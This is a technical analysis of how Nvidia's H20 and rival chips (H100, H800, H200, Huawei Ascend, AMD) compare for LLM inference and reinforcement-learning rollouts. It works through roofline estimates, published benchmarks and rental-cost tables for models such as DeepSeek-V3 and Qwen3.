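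After loading 70 GB of weights, the H20 has 26 GB of memory left and the H100 has 10 GB. If the model has the same layout as Llama 3 70B, each request with a 4,000-token context needs 1.3 GB of cache at 16 bits. The H20 has room for 19 such requests and the H100 for 7, before allowing for working space. Either chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory when full, so the H20 generates 2.7 times as much text, roughly 800 tokens per second against 300. The H200 has room for 52 requests and generates about 1,800 tokens per second.

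The personal notes *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) define the natural step time for decode as the time needed to read the whole memory once, and report that it has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations of HBM. If chips with full memory all take about the same time per step, the chip that can hold the most requests produces the most text, as long as its compute can keep up.

Operators normally run large models on servers with eight linked chips, and this changes the result. The chips divide a single copy of the weights between them. The 70 GB of weights fill most of a single H100's memory but only 11 percent of the server's 640 GB. Going from one chip to eight therefore increases the H100's cache space 57-fold, from 10 to 570 GB, but the H20's only 27-fold, from 26 to 698 GB. With hundreds of requests in the batch, the H20's weak compute slows it down.

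The next table uses the textbook formula to estimate each eight-chip server's total output in tokens per second. The calculation covers only decode and assumes that the chips split the work evenly and lose no time exchanging data.

| Context length (tokens) | 8 × H20 | 8 × H100 | 8 × H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9,900 | 17,000 | 22,800 |
| 16,000 | 4,400 | 4,400 | 6,700 |
| 32,000 | 2,500 | 2,200 | 3,400 |
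| 128,000 | 680 | 550 | 840 |

The H100 server is 1.7 times as fast as the H20 server with short contexts, but the H20 server is about 20 percent faster with very long ones. The two are equally fast at around 16,000 tokens. Long contexts favour the H20 here because the chips spend more of each step reading cache, and because fewer requests fit in memory, which leaves less arithmetic to do.

Even at short contexts, the H100's lead is much smaller than the earlier factor of six. With 256 requests of 4,000 tokens each, the two servers take 11 and 13 milliseconds per step just to read the cache, and more compute would not shorten that time.

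### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which need much larger batches before compute becomes the limit. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token through 8 of 256 experts (separate blocks of weights) plus one that all tokens share. Different tokens use different experts, so the chips must read nearly all the weights to process a large batch, but each of the 256 experts processes only a small part of it.

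*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, by the Chinese developer StepFun (2025), estimates the crossover batch for a mixture-of-experts model by dividing the dense model's crossover batch by the fraction of experts in use. For DeepSeek-V3 that fraction is 9/256, or 3.5 percent, which raises the H20's crossover from 37 to about 1,050 requests and the H100's from 295 to about 8,400. At a batch of 256, a dense model on the H20 is far into the compute-limited range, but DeepSeek-V3's expert layers are still memory-limited on both chips.

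Batches of thousands have to run on many chips, which exchange data over a network. StepFun calculated how sparse a model of DeepSeek-V3's dimensions can be before the network slows it down, at a target of 50 milliseconds per token. On the H800, the version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, at least 5.8 percent of the experts must be active. On the H20, 0.7 percent is enough, because the H20 needs a smaller batch to keep its arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek-V3 is too sparse for the H800 by this measure, and StepFun says the cost of its expert layers there could double or triple in the worst case. DeepSeek works around this by spreading the experts over many chips, using 320 for one copy of the decoding system.

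### Compressed caches

DeepSeek's method of compressing the KV cache, multi-head latent attention (MLA), raises arithmetic intensity, the amount of arithmetic a chip does per number it reads from memory. In each layer, MLA stores one short vector per token, which all 128 attention heads use. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) finds that MLA does 4.25 times as much arithmetic as a typical grouped design while reading about 3.6 times fewer stored numbers, so its intensity is about 15 times as high.

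StepFun calculates that DeepSeek-V3's attention has an intensity of 512 operations per byte with an 8-bit cache. That is just below the H800's ridge point of 591 and seven times the H20's. DeepSeek's attention therefore runs almost six times as fast on an H800 as on an H20, despite the H20's faster memory. By the same method, the intensity is 32 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which uses grouped attention.

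Longer contexts do not change this, because they increase memory reads and arithmetic together. Somala expected long-context work to stay memory-limited even with MLA. For DeepSeek-V3, that is therefore true by a small margin on an H800 or H100 and false on an H20. Patel and Singh also overstate the memory limit when they place decode attention deep in the memory-limited range on essentially all current accelerators.

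Other descriptions of MLA seem to conflict for the same reason. *AMLA* (2025) calls it typically compute-limited and well suited to the H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) finds it memory-limited on the commercial platforms it compares, which include a phone processor. Which limit applies depends on the chip's ridge point. At 16 bits, MLA's intensity is about 242, which is fairly close to the ridge points of the H800 (295) and Huawei's 910C (about 250, based on its reported specifications), so both chips suit MLA well.

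StepFun converted its estimates into costs by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour and an H20 for $0.80. The table gives the theoretical cost in dollars of a million output tokens when every chip is fully used.

| Model | Context length (tokens) | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,000 | 0.068 | 0.164 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32,000 | 0.211 | 0.496 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8,000 | 0.143 | 0.075 |
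| Qwen3 235B | 32,000 | 0.535 | 0.206 |
| Step-3 | 8,000 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| Step-3 | 32,000 | 0.191 | 0.154 |

StepFun was promoting its own model, Step-3, and the calculation ignores the network problem with sparse experts, which understates the cost of running DeepSeek on the H800. But these details are too small to explain why using an H20 instead of an H800 more than doubles the cost of running DeepSeek-V3 and roughly halves the cost of running Qwen3.

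Developers with mostly H20s can also adapt their models to that chip. In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026), of the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, describe an attention design that can run from the same weights in two forms. It can use a compact cache that requires more arithmetic, as in MLA, or a larger, grouped cache that requires less. They timed only the attention step on an H800 and on an H20-3e, a version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The H800 was 3.5 times as fast with the compact form as with the grouped one. The H20-3e was twice as fast with the grouped form, and in that form it was a third faster than the H800.

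When Meng and Pan simulated splitting the attention over eight chips, the grouped form was faster on both, because each chip holds only its own share of the groups but would need a full copy of the compact cache. On a real server with eight H20-3e chips, the grouped form increased the throughput of a converted DeepSeek model by 22 to 35 percent.

The conversion barely changed the model's average score on eight standard tests, but it nearly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Meng and Pan did no further training on this model. When they retrained smaller converted models, the average test scores came close to those of the originals.

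### Lower precision and speculative decoding

If a developer halves the precision of both the weights and the arithmetic, the crossover batch does not change, because the chip reads half the bytes and does twice as many operations per second. The crossover falls if only the weights are stored at half the precision, because reading time halves but compute time does not. This happens with 4-bit weights on the H20 and H100, which have no 4-bit arithmetic and must expand the weights before calculating with them. The crossover drops to about batch 18 on the H20 and 148 on the H100.

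Smaller weights also reduce the H20's advantage in capacity. At 8 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model leaves 2.6 times as much free memory on an H20 as on an H100. At 4 bits, it leaves 61 GB free on an H20 and 45 GB on an H100, so the H20 has only about a third more.

Storing the cache in 4 bits doubles attention's arithmetic intensity if the computation stays at 8 bits. StepFun expects this to help Qwen3 on every chip it considered, since even the doubled intensity of 64 is below the H20's ridge point. DeepSeek-V3 would gain little, because its attention is already near the H800's ridge point and far above the H20's.

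Speculative decoding has much the same effect as a larger batch. A small model, or an extra part of the main one, guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, so the chip reads the weights once for several tokens. With four tokens per request in each pass, the crossover falls to about 9 requests on the H20 and 74 on the H100. A lone user gets faster answers on either chip, but on a busy H20 the extra tokens take time from other requests, and the work on wrong guesses is wasted.

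### Separating prefill from decode

The comparisons so far leave out prefill, which depends on compute. For a 3,600-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.7 seconds on one H20 and about 0.25 seconds on one H100. If the answer is 500 tokens long and the chip is handling no other requests, the H20's faster decode makes up the difference, and both chips finish in a little under 11 seconds.

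With many users, the H20's faster decode does not make up for the time it loses on prompts. If each chip takes as many of these requests as its memory allows, the H20 spends 32 seconds on the prompts of its 19 requests and 12 seconds writing the answers, while the H100 finishes its 7 requests in under 14 seconds. The H20 generates 2.7 times as much text per second in decode alone, but over the whole job the H100 generates about 20 percent more per second.

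Operators can avoid this by running prefill and decode on different chips and sending the finished cache from one to the other. In this example, a single H800 could process prompts fast enough for two or three H20s, which would then only decode. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT divide the work the same way.

StepFun splits each decode step, running attention on one set of chips and the expert layers on another. For Qwen3 with a context of 8,000 tokens, using H20s for attention and H800s for the experts lowers the theoretical cost from $0.075 per million tokens on H20s alone to $0.062. An H20 is therefore worth more to a Chinese company that already owns H800s than to one that doesn't.

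Prefill also requires less computation when a server keeps the cache from earlier in a conversation and processes only the new text. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* that when almost the whole prompt was already cached, prefill used the chip much as decode does. This should benefit both the H20 and agents that return to the same long history at every step.

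### When bandwidth predicts value and when compute does

Databricks' *LLM Inference Performance Engineering Best Practices* says that memory bandwidth predicts the speed of token generation better than peak compute does. This is nearly always true when a dense model serves one user at a time. Databricks also says that large models need large batch sizes to serve many users economically. Compute matters more at those batch sizes, unless long contexts fill the memory first.

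Any serious provider has enough traffic to run large batches. *Entries for July 14, 2026* estimates that a rack of current chips runs economically with about 2,000 simultaneous requests, roughly a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini. Small batches are more typical of private installations and services that charge extra for speed.

Under the roofline model, the H20 is faster than the H100 for work that needs fewer than about 88 operations per byte, and the H100 is faster above that. Grouped attention is well below this threshold, and computation with a dense model's weights is below it up to a batch size of 44. Prefill and DeepSeek's attention are far above it.

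Accounting for price widens the range of workloads that favour the H20. At StepFun's rental prices, reading a byte costs a third as much on an H20 as on an H800, while an operation costs 2.7 times as much. The H20 is therefore cheaper for workloads that perform up to about 220 operations per byte read. Those prices date from 2025, when Chinese companies could no longer legally import H800s, so scarcity may have raised the price of compute.

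The same chip can fall on either side of the line within a day, depending on its workload. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes several configurations for running a single model on H20s, each for a different combination of context length, response time and volume. Any estimate of an H20's value for inference therefore has to assume a particular mix of these workloads.

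## Checking predictions against measured performance

Real systems fall short of the roofline model's predictions by different amounts on different chips. Most published tests of the H20 come from Chinese companies that own many of these chips and want to improve their performance. In these tests, the H20 runs DeepSeek's models better than its compute would suggest but much worse than its memory bandwidth would.

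### What a fair comparison reports

Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, runs DeepSeek-R1 on groups of 16 H20s and offers the service at three speeds. Its engineers published the settings through LMSYS in September 2025. The last column divides output per chip by the number of requests.

| Service tier | Time limit per token (ms) | Requests per chip | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user |
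|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| Pro | 50 | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| Max | 30 | 12 | 423 | 35 |

The same chip produces almost 70 percent more text in the Base tier than in the Max tier, but each user gets it less than half as fast. Output per chip therefore means little without the speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings*, part of the firm's open benchmark InferenceX, compares chips at 50 tokens per second per user, so that a chip can't rank high on total output produced at unacceptably slow speeds.

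A comparison should also give the model, its precision, the length of prompts and answers, and which tokens it counts. DeepSeek's figure of 73,700 input tokens per second per eight-chip H800 server, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats, includes text the server had already processed and saved. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), saved text made up 56 percent of the input, so each server processed about 32,000 new input tokens per second.

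*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) recommends sending test requests at a rate that does not drop when the server falls behind, because otherwise an overloaded server appears to be keeping up. Testers should also use realistic text lengths, wait until the cache memory has filled, and report response times for the slowest one percent of requests as well as the average.

Energy per token depends on the same details. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a small Llama model on an H200. The model used 7.46 joules per output token for 10-token answers and 0.72 joules for 512-token answers. The longer answers took five times as much energy in total, but the fixed energy used to read the prompt was spread over many more tokens.

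Software can change measured performance more than a new chip does. When DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model in April 2026, AMD's MI355X could give each user only one or two tokens per second. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised the chip's throughput more than a hundredfold, as Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. They also found that Nvidia's own serving program, at its default settings, produced invalid text from V4-Pro for over a week without crashing. A speed test would have counted those tokens, so a fair comparison also has to check that the output is valid.

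### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

The claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 dates from 9 November 2023, when Patel, Nishball and Xie of SemiAnalysis wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference". Nvidia had product samples by then but had not started mass production. The article gives the figure alongside the chips' specifications and does not mention a test, a model or a batch size.

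The number was almost certainly a projection, and it is close to the 19 percent advantage that the roofline model predicts for a dense model serving one user. Many people who repeated the number later dropped the condition about batch size, although Somala kept it.

Even with one user, an H20 may need special software to reach that advantage. Siavashi and colleagues explain that the matrix units in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H20, work on blocks of 64 rows, with one row per token. A single request fills one row and wastes the other 63. Unlike the H100, the H20 has too little spare compute to absorb this waste. Without such software, it would be slower than the H100 on the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section. The H20 would take about 30 milliseconds to do 64 rows of arithmetic, while the H100 finishes the whole step in about 21 milliseconds.

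Engineers can avoid most of this waste by swapping the two sides of the multiplication, because the other side works in steps of eight. When Ant Group did this, its H20s produced about 8 percent more text at batch sizes of 2 and 4.

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing the H20 and the H100 with the same model, software and settings, so SemiAnalysis's 20 percent figure is still a prediction three years later.

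### DeepSeek's models on the H20 and its rivals

The closest thing to a direct test is comparing Ant Group's results with DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models, which share an architecture, on H800s. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a DeepSeek decode rate of 1,850 tokens per second per chip, on groups of 144 chips. Analytics Vidhya reports an average speed per user of 20 to 22 tokens per second, which matches Ant Group's Pro tier.

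Two other tests used SGLang, the open-source serving program that Ant Group also uses. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) covers the GB200, a Blackwell chip. The table converts all the results to tokens per second per chip.

| Chip | Prompt length (tokens) | Prefill | Decode | Decode speed per user |
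|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,096 | 2,060 | 675 | 21 |
| H800 | real traffic | 4,030 | 1,850 | 20–22 |
| H100 | 2,000 | 6,540 | 2,790 | – |
| GB200 | 2,000 | 26,160 | 13,390 | – |

At about the same speed per user, the H800 decoded 2.7 times as much text as the H20. StepFun's theoretical costs for DeepSeek-V3, at a context of 8,000 tokens, imply that it should decode about six times as much. The H20 reached roughly half of its theoretical limit and the H800 less than a quarter. One likely reason is that fast chips spend a larger share of their time exchanging data and starting new tasks.

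The true ratio is probably higher than 2.7, because DeepSeek's figure is an average over a day of real traffic, whereas Ant Group's comes from a benchmark. The H100, which has the same compute and memory as the H800 but a faster interconnect, decoded about four times as many tokens as the H20, although the prompts in its test were half as long.

On this model, the H20 delivered between 24 and 36 percent of the decode output of an H100 or H800. This could not have been predicted from its compute alone or its bandwidth alone.

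The result also narrows the cost gap between the H20 and the H800. At StepFun's rental prices of $2.00 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20, a million output tokens cost about $0.30 in chip time on DeepSeek's H800s and $0.33 on Ant Group's H20s. If an H800 could match the H100's result, its cost would fall to $0.20. The H20 is therefore 10 to 65 percent more expensive for decoding DeepSeek's models, compared with 140 percent by StepFun's theoretical figures.

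Ant Group's tests confirm that the H20 runs out of compute. Increasing the load by half, from 32 to 48 requests per chip, raised output by only 6 percent. Longer guesses in speculative decoding made a single request 21 percent faster, but at 32 requests per chip they cut throughput by 18 percent because the chip no longer had idle arithmetic units to check the guesses.

The GB200 decoded 4.8 times as much text as the H100 with only about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Part of the difference came from 4-bit arithmetic in the expert layers; with 8-bit experts, output fell to 9,087 tokens per second. Software improvements also contributed, since LMSYS had measured 7,583 tokens per second on the same system three months earlier.

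### A newer model, and a single user

Bandwidth predicts speed much better when a system serves one user. In August 2026 Ant Group's engineers reported through LMSYS that a server with eight 141-gigabyte H20s produced 271 tokens per second for a single request to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. The best reported figure for Nvidia's B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has 1.67 times the H20's bandwidth and, at the precisions each chip used, about 46 times its compute.

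This was not a matched test, because Ant Group took the B300's speed from someone else's report and compared it with the best of its own results at nine context lengths, which ranged from 183 to 271 tokens per second. Much of Ant Group's speed also came from speculative decoding, which raised it from 38 tokens per second to about 150 or more on two linked H20 servers. How much speculative decoding helps depends on how many guesses the model accepts, and Shan and colleagues warn that real users' text may be harder to guess than a benchmark's.

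With many users, V4-Pro ran at 584 tokens per second per H20, or about 37 per user. Lengthening the context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced throughput by only 7 percent. Shan and colleagues report that V4's design shrinks the KV cache about fiftyfold at a million tokens of context. The smaller cache removes most of the advantage that long contexts give the H20 on models with large caches.

Prefill was slower but workable. Four servers with 32 H20s between them took 43.7 seconds to read a prompt of a million tokens.

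The results also allow a rough cost comparison with the newest Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues estimate that running V4-Pro on the GB300 costs $0.156 per million output tokens, with 8,000-token prompts and 50 tokens per second per user. Ant Group's H20s decoded 417 tokens per second per chip at the same context length and nearly the same speed per user. At $0.80 an hour per chip, that comes to $0.53 per million tokens, over three times as much, even without counting prefill. The two estimates treat chip prices differently, but the gap is large enough that the GB300 would probably be cheaper at any reasonable chip price.

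### Mixing H20s with other chips

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tested giving each chip the work that suits it. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a system that runs attention on H20s and the expert layers on L40S cards, which have slower memory but more than twice the H20's compute. At the prices ByteDance listed, H20s provided 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth as H800s for the same money, while the L40S offered the cheapest compute.

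The engineers ran three mixture-of-experts models with 132 to 317 billion parameters on requests from ByteDance's own services. A typical prompt had 571 tokens and a typical answer had 159, and each token had to arrive within 150 milliseconds. For the same money, the mixed system produced up to 1.86 times as much text as H20s running Nvidia's serving program, and up to 3.24 times as much as H20s running vLLM, an open-source serving program.

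Some of this gain came from ByteDance's software rather than from the mixture of chips. On a cluster with only one kind of chip, MegaScale-Infer still beat Nvidia's program by a factor of 1.28 to 1.9. ByteDance did not report results for its software on H20s alone, so the benefit of adding the L40S is hard to isolate. The older software also did better on H20s than on L40S cards, even after adjusting for price.

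### What the open benchmarks show

InferenceX covers the H100, H200, several AMD chips and Blackwell, and its results show how badly a single benchmark can mislead. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, at 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* lists 982 tokens per second per chip, while SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* lists 74.2. The H200 is 13 times as fast on this task with only 43 percent more bandwidth.

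Memory capacity probably explains much of this. At 8 bits per weight, R1 takes 671 gigabytes. Eight H100s hold 640, so on H100s the model has to run across several servers. Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes. Eight H20s hold 768, which is just enough, and Ant Group runs prefill on single H20 servers.

The H100 configuration was also far from the best possible. InferenceX's highest H100 result at any speed per user is 1,376, counting input and output tokens together. The same mix of input and output would come to about 5,700 at the prefill and decode rates that LMSYS measured on its 96 H100s, though LMSYS used shorter prompts.

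The results differ for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI whose weights fit on one chip at 4-bit precision. The table gives total tokens per second per chip at two speeds per user. The figures come from the ranking mentioned earlier and from SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Chip comparison*, *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* and the latter's counterparts for the MI300X and MI355X. A dagger marks a commonly quoted manufacturer's figure.

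| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | At 50 tokens/s per user | At 72–75 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35† | 8,973 | 7,306 |
| AMD MI300X | 5.3† | 8,067 | 5,938 |
| AMD MI325X | 6.0† | – | 3,543 |
| AMD MI355X | 8.0† | 38,497 | 30,982 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8.0† | 44,489 | – |

Among the first three chips, speed falls as bandwidth rises. The MI325X is essentially an MI300X with more and faster memory, so it should never be slower. Poorly tuned software is the most plausible explanation, so I would not use the MI325X row to judge the hardware. The newer AMD and Nvidia chips have about 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth but are four to five times as fast, partly because they support 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks.

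The H200's huge lead over the H100 on R1 almost disappears on gpt-oss 120B. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Chip Comparison* lists the H200 at 4,908 tokens per second when each user receives 135 tokens per second, about 9 percent more than the H100's results imply at that speed. Extra memory helps much more when a model would not fit without it.

### Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's researchers claim that the Ascend 910C reaches 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, but the figure is repeated without a model, precision, batch size or speed per user, and no published test seems to support it. Based on the specifications, one would expect a higher figure, especially for decode, because the 910C has 96 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth.

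Huawei's own results are better than the claimed 60 percent. Its engineers reported a decode rate of about 1,940 tokens per second per 910C for DeepSeek-R1, at under 50 milliseconds per token. That is slightly above DeepSeek's figure of 1,850 for the H800 and about 70 percent of what LMSYS measured on the H100 with shorter prompts. But Huawei had a strong incentive to tune its system carefully, while DeepSeek's H800 figure comes from ordinary daily traffic. Sixty percent may still be a fair estimate for a customer with less expertise.

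*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a production workload on 16 servers of 910Cs, with prompts averaging 13,000 tokens and answers averaging 2,100. The first token arrived after 0.9 seconds and each later one took 34.8 milliseconds. The 910C can therefore serve long prompts at an acceptable speed for users, but response times alone are not enough to calculate how much text each chip produced.

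There is less evidence for the newer 950DT. Shan and colleagues examined a recording of the chip's activity while it ran the smaller version of DeepSeek V4. They found that Huawei, unlike AMD, had working, optimised software on the day the model was released. They gave no speeds in that article but promised a comparison with the H200 and B200 on the same benchmark.

### Why chips fall short of their peak bandwidth

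A data sheet gives the fastest rate at which a chip can read its memory, but inference often runs at a third of that rate or less. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, one request at a time. Running Qwen-2.5-7B with a context of 2,048 tokens, the L4, a small chip with a bandwidth of 0.3 terabytes per second, achieved 81 percent of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 achieved 27 percent. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast.

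Chen blames the time it takes to start each kernel, one of the hundreds of small programs that make up a decode step. The server's main processor launches them one after another. On an L4, each kernel runs long enough for the processor to prepare the next, but an H100 finishes before the next one is ready and has to wait.

To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence and launches it at once. The H100 became 26 percent faster and the L4 only 3 percent faster, which confirms that launch overhead slows the H100 more. But the gain lifts the H100 only from 27 to 34 percent of its peak bandwidth, so Chen's explanation leaves most of the gap unexplained.

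The 81 percent is also the L4's best result. It reached 35 percent with another model and a context of 16,384 tokens. And Chen used PyTorch, a general toolkit, whereas the serving programs companies use already launch kernels in groups.

But professional serving software does not close the gap. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) used vLLM to run an 8-bit Llama model with 70 billion parameters on four H100s, with 32 requests at a time, 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. Decode used 32 percent of peak memory bandwidth. The chips drew 34 percent of their rated power during decode and 90 percent during prefill.

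Adiletta and colleagues found that an H100 reaches its full bandwidth only when it reads more than about a gigabyte at a time. Most of a model's weight matrices are smaller than that, and splitting them over several chips or storing them at lower precision shrinks them further. Adiletta and colleagues propose a new chip to address these problems, so they had an interest in showing them, but their measurement is close to Chen's.

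Liu's tests on real H20s reached 81 percent of the advertised bandwidth when copying data and 89 percent of the advertised 8-bit compute when multiplying matrices. A whole model would reach lower percentages than these simple operations, but the tests show that the H20's specifications are realistic.

In Chen's tests, the typical share of peak bandwidth achieved fell steadily from the chip with the slowest memory to the one with the fastest, from 69 percent on the L4 to 26 percent on the H100. If this pattern holds for larger models, doubling a chip's peak bandwidth less than doubles its speed for a single user. The pattern would also help explain why the B300's lead over the H20 on V4-Pro was smaller than its lead in bandwidth.

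Utilisation figures can overstate how much useful work a chip is doing. Siavashi and colleagues recorded 72 percent utilisation on an H100 during decode with 32 requests, but half of each 64-row block was empty.

### Which chip is faster for which work

The measurements support a ranking for only some kinds of work. "Similar" means that differences between the tests could easily reverse the order.

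| Workload | Order, fastest first | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, DeepSeek V3 or R1 | GB200, H100, H800, H20 | Fair, with different prompt lengths |
| Decode for many users, DeepSeek V3 or R1 | GB200, H100, then 910C and H800 (similar), H20 | Fair for the H20's last place, weak for the 910C |
| One user, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | B300, H20 with 141 GB | Weak, with one figure from another report |
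| Many users, gpt-oss-120b | B200, MI355X, H200, then H100 and MI300X (similar) | Good for Blackwell's lead, poor for older AMD chips |
| Long contexts, grouped attention | No ranking | Only tests of the attention step |

The missing ranking in the last row matters most for the dispute over the H20, because the roofline model predicts that an H20 server will outperform an H100 server on models with grouped attention and long contexts. Meng and Pan compared the H20 and H800 on the attention step, not on a whole model. Nearly all the large-scale H20 results are for DeepSeek's models, whose attention suits the chip poorly, so the results may understate what an H20 can do with other models.

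The cost rankings are less certain than the speed rankings because Chinese rental prices change when the export rules change. None of these tests measured the H20's energy use per token. A useful next test would run one DeepSeek model and one model with grouped attention on the H20, H100, H200 and 950DT, using the same software where possible and testing several speeds per user.

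## Testing whether inference chips also help train models

Rules that restrict training chips but not inference chips are based on the assumption that inference hardware adds little to training. That assumption was reasonable when models learned almost entirely from existing text. It is less reasonable for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own output, and producing that output requires inference.

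### One round of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe the process in a survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. A round starts with a batch of tasks, such as maths problems. The current model attempts each task several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A program then scores the rollouts, for example by checking the final answer or running the code the model wrote. If no such check exists, another model can score them.

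Next, the training software updates the weights. In GRPO, a common method, it compares each rollout with the others for the same task:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes the text of above-average rollouts more likely and that of below-average ones less likely. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and the chips' work generating that group is wasted. Finally, the system copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts. Each round needs fresh rollouts because the model has changed.

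Generating a rollout is mostly decode, so memory bandwidth usually limits it. The update processes all of a finished rollout's tokens in parallel, as other training does, so compute limits it.

Large batches help less than in ordinary serving, because rollouts differ greatly in length and a round often has to wait for the slowest. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a production run in which the longest response in each step was more than five times the average length. After the short rollouts finish, each chip has only a few long ones left, and the H20 does best with small batches and long contexts.

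Counting only arithmetic greatly understates how much inference chips can help train models. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six: two to process the token and four to work out the corrections to the weights. If the update uses every rollout once, generating the rollouts accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic.

### How much of the work goes to rollouts

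Rollouts take a much larger share of the time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70, 85 and over 90 percent of each step. In their own tests, rollouts took 49 percent for ordinary production-style answers and 58 percent for answers with long reasoning.

*SortedRL* (2026) puts rollouts' share of training time at 70 percent for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and attributes slow generation mainly to HBM bandwidth. *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) puts the share at about 85 percent, and reports that 385 steps of training a 32-billion-parameter model took 11 days on 128 chips. Both papers propose ways to speed up rollouts, which is a reason to choose workloads in which rollouts dominate.

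Training agents also takes time for setting up the software environments they work in. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks with 32 H800s. An average step took 366 seconds, with 54 percent spent on generation, 23 percent on updating the model and 15 percent on setting up the environments.

When rollouts and updates run simultaneously on separate chips, the rollouts' share of chip-hours depends on the number of chips as well as the time. *OrchestrRL* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 40 H800s for rollouts and 32 for updates, and the rollouts still took 1.49 times as long, so they accounted for about 65 percent of the busy chip-hours. Alibaba's production run, which used more than 3,000 chips to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, assigned five chips to rollouts for each one that did updates. Even then, the update chips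 spent up to 62 percent of a round waiting for rollouts.

For reasoning models and agents, half to 85 percent of chip time seems a fair range.

### Splitting the work between H20s and H800s

The most direct test of the H20 comes from *AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that assigns each stage of training to the chips that do it most cheaply. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on maths problems and compared costs at rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20. The H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient for rollouts, and the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient for updates.

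At those prices, one H20 generated about 95 percent as much rollout text as one H800 but did only about a ninth of the training work. With DeepSeek's models, by contrast, the H800 decoded 2.7 times as much as the H20. Yan and colleagues used small models with grouped attention, which suits the H20.

Yan and colleagues list impossibly high dollar costs per token, though an error in the units would not affect the ratios. They also list the H800 with 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth instead of the usual 3.35, and with about three quarters of its usual compute. If they used a slower version of the card, the test makes the H20 look better than it would against a standard H800.

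The whole system better shows what an H20 is worth to a developer. A cluster costing $86.64 an hour trained all three models about as fast as 24 H800s costing $126.72 an hour. The prices imply that the cheaper cluster had 8 H800s and 24 H20s, so 24 H20s replaced 16 H800s. For a Chinese company that cannot buy more H800s, being able to replace them matters more than saving money.

Clusters of H20s alone did much worse. For the same money, they trained the 14-billion-parameter model about two thirds as fast as H800s alone, and the 7-billion-parameter model about half as fast.

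In *StreamRL*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and StepFun, tested the effect of separating rollouts from updates and the effect of mixing hardware individually. Using only H800s, they compared a shared system, in which the same chips alternate between rollouts and updates, with one in which each stage has its own chips. For a 72-billion-parameter model, better scheduling raised throughput by 8 percent over the shared system. Separating the stages and passing on each rollout as soon as it was finished brought the total gain to 23 percent, and letting rollouts run one step behind the updates brought it to 48 percent.

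They then moved the rollouts for a 7-billion-parameter model to 32 H20s in another data centre and kept the updates on H800s. For the same money, throughput rose by 23 to 31 percent. The two sites exchanged little except finished rollouts and new weights, so an ordinary dedicated link of 80 gigabits per second was enough.

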